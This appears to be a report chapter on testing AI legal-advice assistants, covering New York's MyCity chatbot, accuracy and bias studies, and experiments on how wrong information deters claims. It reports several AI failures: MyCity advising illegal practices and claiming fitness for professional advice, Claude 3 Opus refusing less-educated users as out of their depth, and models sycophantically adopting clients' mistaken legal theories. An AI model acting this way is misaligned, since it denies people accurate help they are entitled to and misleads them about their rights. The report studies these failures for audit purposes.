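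A test this small can show that a particular failure happens and how. A chatbot inferred a disability from a few remarks about a child's behaviour and built a legal strategy on it. A deployer can turn that into a test case and run it a hundred times. The charity called the test a pilot and planned a larger one with more raters and scenarios in Spanish. It did not report putting the four scenarios to Seedmore, the assistant whose answers it can fix.

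### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners follow city rules. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024, The Markup, an American non-profit newsroom, made the chatbot's errors public in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. Its reporters had typed in questions that a landlord or employer might ask.

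When asked whether buildings had to accept tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, the chatbot answered no. City law forbids landlords to discriminate by source of income, with a small exception for some buildings where the owner's family lives. Rosalind Black, a housing director at Legal Services NYC, then tried the chatbot herself. It told her that a landlord could lock out a tenant, which is illegal once someone has lived there for 30 days, and that the city did not restrict rents, although many flats are rent-stabilised. The chatbot also wrongly said that employers could take workers' tips and did not have to tell staff about schedule changes, and that shops could refuse cash.

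A few days later, Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the chatbot had also suggested employers could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, not disclosing a pregnancy or refusing to cut their dreadlocks.

Each of these errors denied a right that a tenant, worker or customer had, and the person reading it was usually the landlord, employer or business. A landlord who believed the answer about vouchers would turn applicants away, and the applicants would not know that a city chatbot had contributed. An audit that uses only tenants' and workers' questions would miss harm caused in this way. The Markup could not establish whether anyone had acted on the answers.

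The newsroom also found by accident that testers need to ask each question more than once. One reporter got the right answer about vouchers, but ten colleagues who asked the same question all got the wrong one. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), a tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if the landlord did not make repairs, and got a flat no. Reporters entered the same words twice and got drastically different replies.

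Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city added a notice telling visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city later improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025, the city extended the chatbot to general city services.

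The city reported that the chatbot was over 95 percent accurate. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the office running the chatbot had calculated this figure by dividing by the number of prompts it recorded rather than the number of questions people asked. Using the questions asked, the auditors got between 84.8 and 92.7 percent for August 2025. In one weekly sample of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, it left 23 about government services unanswered. The auditors also doubted the underlying reports, which listed no inconsistent answers that month, although the auditors' own tests easily found some.

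User ratings did not show whether the assistant's answers were accurate. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 users left a thumbs up or down, of which 50 were down. The city argued that only about 2 percent of all responses received negative feedback, which assumes that everyone who gave no rating was satisfied. The auditors preferred to count only rated answers, of which 71 percent were negative, but people who rate an answer are probably more annoyed than the rest. Users may also be pleased with a wrong answer, as a landlord might be on reading that he can refuse vouchers.

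New York City ended the chatbot because of its cost and reputation. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of the new mayor's transition team had seen the newsroom's stories and proposed cutting the chatbot to save money. Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026. New York still uses other AI tools, and City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found in July that an office meant to assess the city's algorithms and handle complaints about them was overdue, with no sign that it existed.

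### How accurate the answers are now

Early worries about AI and law centred on invented citations. Ryan and Hardie mention someone in Manchester who went to court without a lawyer and reportedly relied on fictitious cases from ChatGPT. Invented cases still matter in court, but a tenant texting their landlord needs the right rule more than a case name. Liang and colleagues count fabricated citations as one of seven kinds of serious failure, alongside law from the wrong jurisdiction, unsupported amounts and failing to ask for a fact that decides the answer.

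Their study is the closest recent one to what a deployer would do. They wrote 2,000 questions about renting in New South Wales and held back 300 for the final test. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The simplest version of the system answered from retrieved legal texts. Later versions also checked that the texts applied to the tenant's situation, checked each statement against its source, and chose whether to answer, ask for more information, decline or refer the tenant elsewhere.

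Accuracy rose only from 82.3 to 84.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, but the share of replies with a serious failure fell from 20.7 to 5.7 percent. A reply can reach the right conclusion and still give the tenant a wrong deadline, an error the accuracy score does not count. The final step, choosing how to respond, raised the share of questions that got the right type of response from 69.0 to 88.7 percent.

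Larger models do well on multiple-choice tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 such questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5 percent right, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 86.9 percent and GPT-5.4 with 85.9 percent. The models also wrote free-text answers to 737 other questions, where Gemini scored only 0.447 out of 1 on an automatic measure of correctness. This score is not the share of answers it got right, because the measure compares each answer with a reference text and can mark down a correct answer with different content. Still, a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to the quality of free-text answers, which are what users read.

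Scores were lower for employment law in *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026). Across 12 kinds of task, the best general model scored 0.61 and a model the researchers had trained on labour law scored 0.68. Older models built for legal work scored about 0.29, so a label such as "legal AI" does little to guarantee good performance.

On benefits, the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation that helped to build the CitizenQuery questions, found that the models were generally accurate but that some answers were badly wrong. One model's answer understated the right to Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people raising a child whose parents have died, by wrongly excluding carers who get other benefits for the child. Another model's answer overstated a pregnant woman's entitlements by including a maternity grant that is not available in Scotland, where she lived.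 The models also became less accurate when researchers made them more concise, which is a problem for deployers that want short answers for phone screens.

The two studies that report accuracy as a plain percentage found that their best systems were 84 percent accurate in New South Wales and 90.5 percent accurate in Colombia. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, so current accuracy is probably higher. A deployer still cannot rely on another assistant's figure, because its own assistant has different instructions and source documents, and its users ask different questions.

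### How a good score can mislead

Testing an assistant only with well-written questions can make it look better than it is. The New York auditors typed "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and got nothing useful. When they changed the ending to "5 year old kid", they got a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the result. An auditor who corrects users' grammar before running the test would miss these differences. People with learning disabilities or limited English are among the most likely to write such questions, but finding out whether answers differ between groups of users requires a separate test.

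Test questions also tend to contain every fact that matters, because a lawyer wrote them, but real users leave facts out. The Open Data Institute describes a small charity that asked about its tax deadline and got the standard one for individuals, because the model did not ask what legal form the charity took. To test for this, the deployer can split each case into what the tenant types and a sheet of facts that the tester reveals only if the assistant asks. In the heater case, the sheet might include that the tenant told the landlord about the heater by phone three weeks ago. An assistant that asks should score higher than one that guesses correctly.

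The law can change after an assistant is tested. Rolling tenancies replaced fixed-term ones in England on 1 May 2026. *AI tools provide inconsistent rental property advice* (Loc, 2026) describes how an estate agency asked three tools that autumn what to look for when renting a flat. Claude mentioned the change. Google's AI Mode advised checking whether the contract was fixed-term or rolling, and ChatGPT suggested looking for a break clause, though it was describing the UK as a whole and the change covers only England. One question from an estate agency is weak evidence about the three tools in general. But a tenant who relies on the old rule may think they cannot leave until the end of a term that no longer binds them.

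Full Fact saw similar problems in its daily tests, where some models gave outdated information as current. The answer key can also become outdated, so that an assistant giving the new rule is marked wrong. The deployer should put a review date on every answer in the key and rerun the affected questions when a law takes effect. It should also watch for answers that rely on rules not yet in force. In Georgia, one chatbot impressed the charity by citing a new state bill on foster children's enrolment, but the governor had not yet signed it.

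Averages are the hardest problem to spot. Suppose an audit of 400 answers, all to people with a valid claim, produces these errors:

| Topic (100 answers each) | Understated | Overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 2 | 3 |
| Deposits | 3 | 2 |
| Benefits | 24 | 1 |
| Refunds | 1 | 24 |
| All topics | 30 | 30 |

The assistant told 24 of every 100 people who asked about benefits that they were entitled to less than the law gives them, even though it is 85 percent accurate and its errors seem to balance overall. At the claim rates from the earlier example, 50 percent after a correct answer and 5 percent after a wrong one, those 24 answers would lead to 10.8 fewer valid claims per 100 people who asked. The overstated refund answers don't make up for this, because they went to other people. An assistant could also have the same 85 percent accuracy and understate rights in all 60 of its errors.

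The deployer therefore needs to count the errors in each direction for each topic, and to check enough answers for those counts to be reliable. If errors were equally likely to go either way, a set of five would still all go in the same direction one time in sixteen. A topic with only a handful of errors needs more questions before anyone can say that its errors tend to go one way.

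## Checking whether the answer depends on who asks

An assistant may be right more often for some people than for others, as it was for groups A and B in the earlier invented example. A paired test can find such a gap. The tester writes two versions of the same legal facts that differ in one respect, such as the tenant's dialect, sex or age. The tester sends each version to the assistant many times and compares how often it says that the landlord has to repair the heater.

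### Setting up the pairs

Before running the test, a legal specialist has to decide whether the detail should change the answer. A landlord's duty to repair a heater doesn't depend on the tenant's sex or fluency in written English. But statutory redundancy pay in England depends partly on age, and some visas rule out most benefits. The specialist should write a separate correct answer for each version. If the correct answers are the same, a consistent difference between the assistant's replies is unequal treatment. If the correct answers differ, the tester marks each reply against the correct answer for its version, because an assistant that ignores a visa condition also fails the user.

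The tester can state the trait, imply it with a name, or rewrite the question in a dialect or in a learner's English. If the assistant keeps notes about a user between conversations, the tester can also put the trait in those notes. Asking the same question in another language is a paired test too, and Wang and Suresh found that it changed which country's rules the models assumed.

The tester also needs a pair of questions that should get different replies, such as one from a tenant who told the landlord about the heater and one from a tenant who never did. Without such a pair, an assistant that advised everyone to see a solicitor would pass every comparison, because it treats all users alike.

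### Benefits and legal questions

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether a person's earlier messages affect a model's answers about the law. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, from a dataset that records each person's sex, age and ethnicity. They added the same questions to the end of every conversation, 100 about legal rights and 100 about American government benefits. This made about 800,000 prompts per topic for each of two open models, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion). The models had to answer yes or no.

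Both models told women and non-binary people that they were eligible for benefits less often than they told men, although sex did not affect eligibility. The gaps that Kearney and colleagues plot are small, at most roughly 0.05 in log odds, or about one percentage point on a question where the model is otherwise equally likely to answer yes or no.

Half of the benefits questions described someone who qualified and half described someone who did not. So a lower rate of yes answers for women than for men could mean that the models wrongly said no to more women who qualified, wrongly said yes to fewer women who did not, or both. Only the wrong no answers would suppress valid claims. Kearney and colleagues measured whether the answers were consistent, but not whether they were correct.

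The researchers counted how often each model's answers to legal questions favoured the user over the other side, for example by answering yes to "Can I refuse to let my employer track my location through my phone?" Llama 3 favoured women and non-binary people more often than men. Compared with White users, Qwen3 favoured Black users more often and users of mixed ethnicity less often. Across all the groups, the two models tended to lean in opposite directions (correlation −0.52), so a deployer that switches between them could reverse which users get the more favourable answers.

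The study's design makes these results hard to apply to ordinary use. Kearney and colleagues paired each legal question with the American city for which the model was least certain, which probably makes the gaps larger than usual. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the study cannot separate the effect of ethnicity from that of region. The models gave non-binary people significantly different answers from men on 10 to 20 percent of questions, but about 5 percent would show a significant difference by chance.

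### A Czech divorce

Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) found much larger gaps in a study of one family dispute. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, they asked four models how much of the children's time each parent in a divorcing couple should get under Czech law, which does not distinguish between mothers and fathers. Each prompt gave one parent one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking, violence towards the other parent, or moving the children to Prague without consent. Half of the prompts called the parents Adam and Eve, and the other half called them Parent 1 and Parent 2. They ran each combination 20 times, for 720 prompts per model, and got 2,494 usable answers in all.

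The table shows the average share of time for the parent with the problem.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Eve's lead over Adam | Parent 2's lead over Parent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 4.0 points | −1.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 17.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 7.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |

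The last column matters because Eve and Parent 2 both come second in the story, took the parental leave and earn less, and parental leave could properly affect a court's decision. Llama 3.3 gave Eve no more of a lead than it gave Parent 2, so the names explain none of its gap. They explain most of Claude Haiku's gap. When the problem was moving the children to Prague, however, most of Claude Haiku's gap came from something other than the names. It gave Adam 29 percent and Eve 70 percent, compared with 34 percent for Parent 1 and 65 percent for Parent 2.

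When asked about a parent who was violent towards the other parent, Claude Haiku gave that parent 27 percent if he was called Adam, 68 percent if she was called Eve and about 30 percent if the parent had no name. Eve's figure looks odd and may be a recording error. If the model listed Adam's share first and the script credited it to Eve, her real share would be 32 percent, close to the others. This is hard to check because Harašta and colleagues generally did not keep the models' full replies. They call their results preliminary and ran no significance tests. A deployer should keep every reply and read some of those behind any large gap.

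Such a test also has to distinguish the law from how courts decide cases. Czech courts gave sole custody to the mother in 64.5 percent of cases in 2024, down from 86.6 percent in 2012. A model that forecasts a court's decision might predict more time for mothers even though the law is neutral. But a father who mistakes that forecast for a statement of his rights may not ask for time he could have had.

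### Why one signal of identity is not enough

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result of a paired test can depend on how the tester signals who is asking. The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and law to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. In a typical legal question, a New Hampshire worker who got no overtime pay asked whether the employer was breaking the law. The prompts signalled race or sex through a first name, an earlier conversation or a remembered note that stated it, and some signalled race through African American Vernacular English. The correct answer did not depend on the user's race or sex.

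On legal questions, some signals of a user's race made GPT-5.2's answers more favourable to Black users than to White users, and others made them less favourable. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, two signals significantly contradicted each other for race, and the same was true in eight of the nine for sex. A tester who used only one signal would have found a gap in the opposite direction from most signals 32 percent of the time for race and 23 percent for sex.

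One reason is that the models rarely recognised the less direct signals. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99 percent of the time when the prompt stated their race, 10 percent of the time from dialect, and less than 2 percent of the time from earlier conversations. Kearney and colleagues relied on earlier conversations, so the differences they found may come more from the topics and style of those conversations than from any guess about the person. The prompt's reading level was also related to the answer for every model and topic.

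Tonneau and colleagues repeated some GPT-5.2 prompts five times to see how much of this was chance. The model answered yes to between 27 and 38 percent of legal questions, depending on the signal. The standard deviation between repeated runs was at most 2.1 percentage points, so chance alone does not explain the range.

A deployer should therefore use several signals and report the gap for each one instead of an average. The best source of signals is the way its own users write. Tonneau and colleagues also warn that a model reached through an API may behave differently from the public product, which can have extra instructions and filters, so the deployer should test the public version.

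### Less education and weaker English

The clearest evidence of worse answers for people with less education comes from older models. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B by putting a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. One biography described a neuroscientist from Boston, and another described Alexei, who had little schooling and wrote in broken English about his Russian village.

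On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for those with weaker English. Claude 3 Opus had the largest gaps. In a separate comparison, it got 95.6 percent of the science questions right when given no biography and 69.3 percent right for a less educated user from Iran. It refused to answer 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, against 3.6 percent when given no biography. Some of its refusals gave the reason that the subject was outside the user's life experience, although it answered the same question correctly for others. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less educated foreign users slightly less often than they refused questions with no biography.

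A refusal of this kind could stop someone from pursuing a valid claim for unpaid wages or a deposit. But the study used general-knowledge questions, not requests for advice about the user's own rights, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the invented biographies were caricatures that may exaggerate the effect.

Nobody appears to have repeated this test on current models. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that GPT-4 and a Llama model refused no one who asked for career advice, whatever their stated identity. However, GPT-4 hedged more with younger users, scoring 0.73 to 0.77 on a measure of tentative language, compared with 0.40 to 0.50 with older users. People may be less likely to pursue a legal claim after a tentative answer, even if it is correct.

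*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) is the closest test of newer models, though its models decided complaints instead of giving advice. Priest took real complaints by American customers of financial firms and had AI models rewrite each one in 36 styles, which varied by the writer's age, education, social class and whether they lived in a city. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a third system called Jev then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

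On 1,000 held-out complaints, the largest gap between groups in the share awarded money was 0.47 percentage points. It came from GPT-4o-mini, which awarded money in about 8.6 percent of its decisions and did so more often for college-educated writing. This suggests that education affects these models' answers much less than Claude 3 Opus's, but the task was different and nobody told the models how educated the writer was. Priest did not test writers with English as a second language, so it is unclear whether newer models give them worse answers.

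Decisions on individual complaints were less stable than the group averages. GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8 percent of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3 percent of the time. These differences mostly cancelled out, so they barely affect a comparison between groups, but they still matter to a customer who would have been paid if the complaint had been worded differently.

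Priest also checked whether the rewriting had changed any facts. One AI checker found changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3 percent of the versions, and another found such changes in 11.7 percent. Leaving out the flagged versions hardly reduced the disagreement in the decisions. Even so, a deployer that uses a model to write its test questions should have a person compare the facts in each pair.

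Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the model decided nearly removed GPT-4o-mini's education gap, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps and did not make decisions on individual complaints clearly more stable.

### How the person tells the story

People with the same problem also describe it differently. One tenant in a cold home writes that the landlord is breaking the law, while another apologises for asking and supposes the cold is their own fault. These differences may be related to class, age or past experience, so the model can give unequal answers even if it ignores the person's identity.

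*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 461 cases from Chinese and American courts. For each case, legal experts separated what the client believed from what the court found. A model then played the client in four ways: cooperative, dependent (unsure and deferring to the lawyer), withdrawn (giving short answers) and adversarial. The model being tested could ask up to ten questions before writing a legal analysis, which AI judges scored against the court's findings.

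The models did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones, mainly because they drew out fewer of the facts. Adversarial clients, who challenged the lawyer, fared almost as well as cooperative ones. GPT-5.5, the best model, scored only 0.576 out of 1 for asking the follow-up questions the experts thought necessary. An assistant that asks too few questions will therefore fail unsure and reluctant people most.

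The models also tended to accept the client's own legal theory. A Chinese factory worker had signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan on the day they left hospital, before anyone had assessed the injury. The worker thought the agreement was invalid because the factory had applied pressure. The appeal court rejected the invalidity argument but cancelled the agreement as grossly unfair, because the worker had signed without key information and for far less than the law provided. Olmo-3-32B-Think based its analysis on invalidity and misreported the payment as 40,000 yuan. A worker who followed that analysis would still make a claim, but might lose a case that could be won by arguing gross unfairness.

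This habit of agreeing with the user is called sycophancy. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) traces it to training on human feedback, which has rewarded agreement over accuracy. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who know little about a topic rate an answer more highly when it confirms what they already believe.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines a response as sycophantic when the user expresses a belief or preference, the model moves towards it, and accuracy or independent judgment suffers as a result. By this definition, an assistant can sympathise with a worried tenant without being sycophantic, as long as it also explains that the landlord has to fix the heater.

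Every client in DLawBench came from a court case, so someone in the dispute had already named an injury, blamed another person and made a claim. The benchmark can show models agreeing with clients who overestimate their case, but it does not include people who never complained because they blamed themselves. If models agree with those people too, they will tell them they have nothing to claim. Bumiller interviewed people who had dropped discrimination cases and often blamed themselves, and such a reply could stop people like them from pursuing a claim. Deployers can test this prediction.

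The test needs a neutral version of each question, because a model that gets the neutral version wrong may simply not know the law. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model gives the right answer to a neutral prompt. The tester adds an opinion to the neutral version but no new facts. For example, adding "I suppose it's my own fault" should not change the advice about the heater, but adding "I hit the heater with a hammer" should, because it is a new fact.

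### A worked comparison

Suppose a deployer writes 40 housing cases, 20 in which the tenant has a valid claim and 20 in which they don't. The deployer sends each case ten times in each of five versions, which gives 200 replies for each kind of case in each version. The hesitant version adds "I'm probably being silly", and the confident one adds "I know my rights". All the numbers are invented.

| Version | Valid claim: replies saying the tenant has a right | No valid claim: replies saying the tenant has a right | Correct overall |
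|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 180 of 200 | 16 of 200 | 91.0% |
| Neutral, sent again | 178 | 18 | 90.0% |
| Neutral, reworded | 174 | 20 | 88.5% |
| Hesitant | 150 | 10 | 85.0% |
| Confident | 188 | 50 | 84.5% |

Sending the neutral version again changed the first count by 2, and rewording it changed the count by 6. Differences of this size are to be expected when nothing important has changed. The hesitant version got 30 fewer correct answers, a much larger difference of 15 percentage points. The deployer should still try several hesitant wordings, in case one phrase is responsible.

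The strength of the evidence also depends on how the 30 lost answers are spread over the 20 cases. If three cases went from ten correct answers to none and the rest did not change, the evidence is weak. Three changes would all go the same way by chance one time in four, and a different set of cases might have shown no gap. If 15 cases each lost two answers, chance would produce such a one-sided result only about once in 16,000 times. Adding new cases is therefore more useful than repeating the same ones. To reliably detect a gap between 90 and 85 percent, a deployer needs about 700 independent replies per version.

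A deployer that tests many traits will also find some gaps by chance. With ten traits and the usual 5 percent threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent. To guard against this, Priest first explored 2,000 complaints, then tested the main predictions once on 1,000 new ones. A deployer can do the same on a smaller scale by checking any gap on new cases before acting on it.

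Hesitant and confident tenants got nearly the same share of correct answers, but the errors would deter some valid claims and encourage some invalid ones. At the claim rates from the earlier example, the hesitant wording would lead tenants to make 6.75 fewer claims than the neutral wording per 100 tenants who have a valid claim. The confident wording would add about 6 invalid claims per 100 tenants who do not. Real hesitant tenants may also act on a correct answer less often than confident ones, which would make the difference in claims between them larger than the difference in answers.

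## Testing whether the answer changes what people do

A deployer can learn from an audit how often its adviser is wrong and who gets the wrong answers, but not what people do next. The earlier examples used invented figures, assuming that 50 percent of people with a valid claim make it after a correct answer and 5 percent after a wrong one. To replace those figures, the deployer needs an experiment that randomly assigns the answer each person sees. The groups will then be alike in other respects, including how angry or frightened people are, so a large difference in what they do must come from the answers.

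No published experiment appears to have done this with an AI adviser and then counted the claims. The closest evidence comes from leases.

### Tenants with an unenforceable lease term

Some leases contain terms that no court would enforce, and tenants who read them are misinformed in the same way as tenants whose chatbot understates their rights. Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, tested the effect of these terms in three experiments with people in Massachusetts. An earlier study by Furth-Matzkin found at least one such term in 73 percent of 70 leases from the state, and found that about half of tenants who had a problem with their rental looked at the lease because of it.

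In the first experiment, 397 people imagined that they had found a flat in Boston, then read and signed a lease. The leases were identical except for one clause. In one version, the landlord accepted liability for damage caused by the landlord's negligence. In another, the landlord denied all such liability, a clause that Massachusetts law forbids. A third had no clause on the subject. Participants then read that they had complained about a leaking roof two months earlier, and that rain had now come through it and damaged their television, which would cost $200 to repair. They wrote down what they would do, and two coders who did not know the purpose of the study sorted the replies.

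| What people said they would do | Landlord accepts liability | No clause | Landlord denies liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the television themselves | 2% | 16% | 23% |
| Contact the landlord | 71% | 48% | 42% |
| Look for more information | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Get legal advice or take legal action | 18% | 22% | 25% |

Furth-Matzkin says people with the unenforceable clause were about eight times as likely to pay for the television as those with the enforceable one, and elsewhere says about ten times. The percentages give a ratio of 11.5 in this experiment and about 7 in the third. The ratio is unstable because only about three people in a group of 130 with the enforceable clause gave up. The difference of about 20 percentage points is a better guide to how many claims a false statement might deter. Among participants who were renting at the time, the difference was 15 points.

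Among people whose lease had no clause on liability, and so told them nothing, 16% gave up. The false clause raised that share by 7 percentage points, and the true one lowered it by 14. So a correct answer may add more claims than a wrong one removes, because many tenants who are told nothing already assume they have to pay.

A combined 89 percent would contact the landlord or turn to the law with the enforceable clause, compared with 67 percent with the unenforceable one. This 22-point gap is about half the 45-point gap in the invented example. A chatbot's reply might have a larger effect than a lease clause because it directly answers the tenant's own question.

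The second experiment tested whether people would find the right answer themselves. Furth-Matzkin gave 105 people the same leases and story, then asked whether the landlord had to pay. She let them use any source they liked and offered a $2 bonus for the right answer. Of those whose lease had the enforceable clause, 89 percent correctly said yes, compared with 72 percent of those with no clause and 32 percent of those with the unenforceable one.

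The unenforceable clause also made people less likely to check. Ninety-one percent of people with no clause searched the web, compared with 57 percent of those with the unenforceable clause. Among people with the unenforceable clause, 52 percent of those who searched got the right answer, compared with 6 percent of those who did not. With the enforceable clause, 87 percent of searchers were right. Most people who searched spent ten minutes or less. These groups are small, with only about 20 people searching after reading the unenforceable clause, and people decided for themselves whether to search.

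In the third experiment, Furth-Matzkin told half of the 405 participants that landlords have a legal duty to make repairs and cannot use a lease to escape liability for neglecting it. The table shows the effect on participants whose lease contained the unenforceable clause.

| People with the unenforceable clause | Not told the law | Told the law |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay for the television themselves | 22% | 5% |
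| Thought they would probably win in court | 25% | 74% |
| Would probably start proceedings if the landlord refused to pay | 35% | 53% |

When participants had the correct information, the type of lease no longer made a significant difference to any of these results. But they read a short, accurate statement straight after a story about an imaginary landlord. A real tenant has to find that statement among others, believe it over the lease they signed, and face a landlord who can decline to renew it.

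Everyone in these experiments had a valid claim, and no lease gave tenants more rights than the law does. The experiments therefore provide evidence about the suppression of valid claims, but not about how many invalid claims people would make if advice overstated their rights.

### Workers with non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a rival for some time after leaving a job. Some American states refuse to enforce most of them. Prescott and Starr (2024) found that employees tend to believe non-competes, including their own, are binding even when they are clearly unenforceable. This belief makes them think their employer is more likely to sue if they leave for a competitor, and probably leads them to pass up better jobs.

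The best evidence that non-compete clauses change behaviour comes from a field experiment in *Clause and Effect*, by Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr. They worked with two finance firms that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. They randomly varied the pay, whether the contract had a non-compete, how prominent the clause was and how long it lasted. Removing the clause increased movement between the two competing firms by 30 to 57 percent and raised workers' total earnings from them by 12 to 16 percent.

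Many of the recruiters seemed unaware of the clause until the firm contacted them after the job had ended. What people hear when they are deciding may therefore matter more than what they signed, and that is usually when they get an AI adviser's reply. But Cowgill and colleagues removed real restrictions, whereas an adviser can only correct a mistaken belief about one, so the size of their effect does not carry over to advice.

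### Whether people follow AI legal advice

A chatbot may lack the authority of a contract, so a deployer also needs evidence on whether people act on its advice. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) put 18 legal problems about traffic, planning and property to ChatGPT and to British lawyers. People in the UK then rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

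In the first experiment, 50 people who did not know who had written the answers rated ChatGPT's 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. Another 50 people saw each answer labelled with its source, and their average ratings, 7.42 for ChatGPT and 7.30 for the lawyers, were too close to show a clear difference. When 78 new people repeated the unlabelled version, they again rated ChatGPT's answers higher, at 7.08 to 6.82. In the last experiment, 110 people told the two kinds of answer apart better than chance.

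ChatGPT's lead was small, and people were willing to act on both kinds of answer. The "written by an LLM" label did not reduce confidence in the AI's answers. This matters more to a deployer, because a notice that an answer comes from an AI will probably not stop people relying on it.

The experiments measured how willing people were to act on the advice, whether or not it was good. In one case, a council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised the owner to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits usually needs no planning permission, and that the rules restrict its material or colour only in special cases such as conservation areas. An owner who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

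Wrong advice can also stop people from admitting they are unsure. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), researchers ran five experiments outside law, using questions chosen so that the AI usually got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer, but those with access to AI advice almost never did. Without a reward for accuracy, they answered more questions and felt more confident than people without AI, but were right about a third as often. Some must have been led away from answers they already had or could have worked out. Paying participants for accuracy made them consult the AI less and get more answers right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

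The questions were designed to mislead, so real users will do better than this. But a tenant who doesn't know whether the landlord has to fix something may ring an advice line, and a confident wrong answer removes the reason to call. Similarly, tenants in Furth-Matzkin's study searched less after reading a false clause than after reading nothing.

People who use AI for real legal problems seldom mention checking its advice. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) collected 153 first-hand accounts posted on Reddit between January 2023 and January 2026. About 17 percent mentioned checking the advice against another model, an authoritative source or a professional. In about 20 percent of the discussions, the person had posted the advice for other users to assess, early enough for the comments to affect the decision. Some of the others may have checked without saying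 so. People who write about their case on Reddit are unusual, so the study cannot show how people who don't post there behave.

### Who responds when claiming gets easier

Even a correct and persuasive answer will not reach everyone equally. The largest trials on this point concern public benefits and use letters and telephone help.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, studied about 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. Over nine months, 6 percent of people who were not contacted enrolled, compared with 11 percent of those told they were likely eligible and 18 percent of those also offered help with the application. The people who enrolled because of the information or the help had higher incomes and were healthier than those who enrolled without either.

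Take-up tripled, from 6 to 18 percent, while the average need of new claimants fell. Many of the neediest people may have enrolled as well, so this does not mean they lost anything. But help that everyone can use tends to first reach people for whom a letter and a phone call are enough. A deployer that reported only the rise in take-up would miss the fall in average need.

Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, ran a similar trial with the American tax authority. They wrote to 35,050 people who had not claimed a tax credit for low earners despite an earlier notice. A second mailing alone prompted more claims, and so did a simpler layout and a prominent figure for how much the person could get. Text meant to reduce stigma or the fear of an audit made no difference. Either these worries were not holding people back, or a few reassuring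 lines could not remove them. Bumiller's interviews with discrimination victims make the second explanation plausible for other kinds of claim.

A landlord may have a reason to retaliate against a tenant who pursues a legal right, while an agency that receives a benefits application usually does not. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025) summarises a trial in an Arizona housing court. Researchers sent tenants facing eviction a link to a website where they could look up their case, explore defences, sign up for text reminders, download arguments and automatically fill in an answer to the court. An AI adviser might offer similar help.

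The link had no overall effect on whether tenants attended court or how their cases ended. But Hispanic tenants who received it became more likely to face a writ of restitution, the order that lets a landlord retake the home. Corporate landlords became less likely to drop cases against tenants who received it.

The researchers suggest that many of these tenants would otherwise have paid the rent or settled. After reading the materials, some may have resisted enough to provoke the landlord into pressing for eviction, but not enough to win. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, and the differences between groups could be due to chance, so another trial would have to repeat the result before anyone relied on it. The result is still a warning to deployers that some tenants could end up worse off for acting on accurate information.

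### Trials of AI help so far

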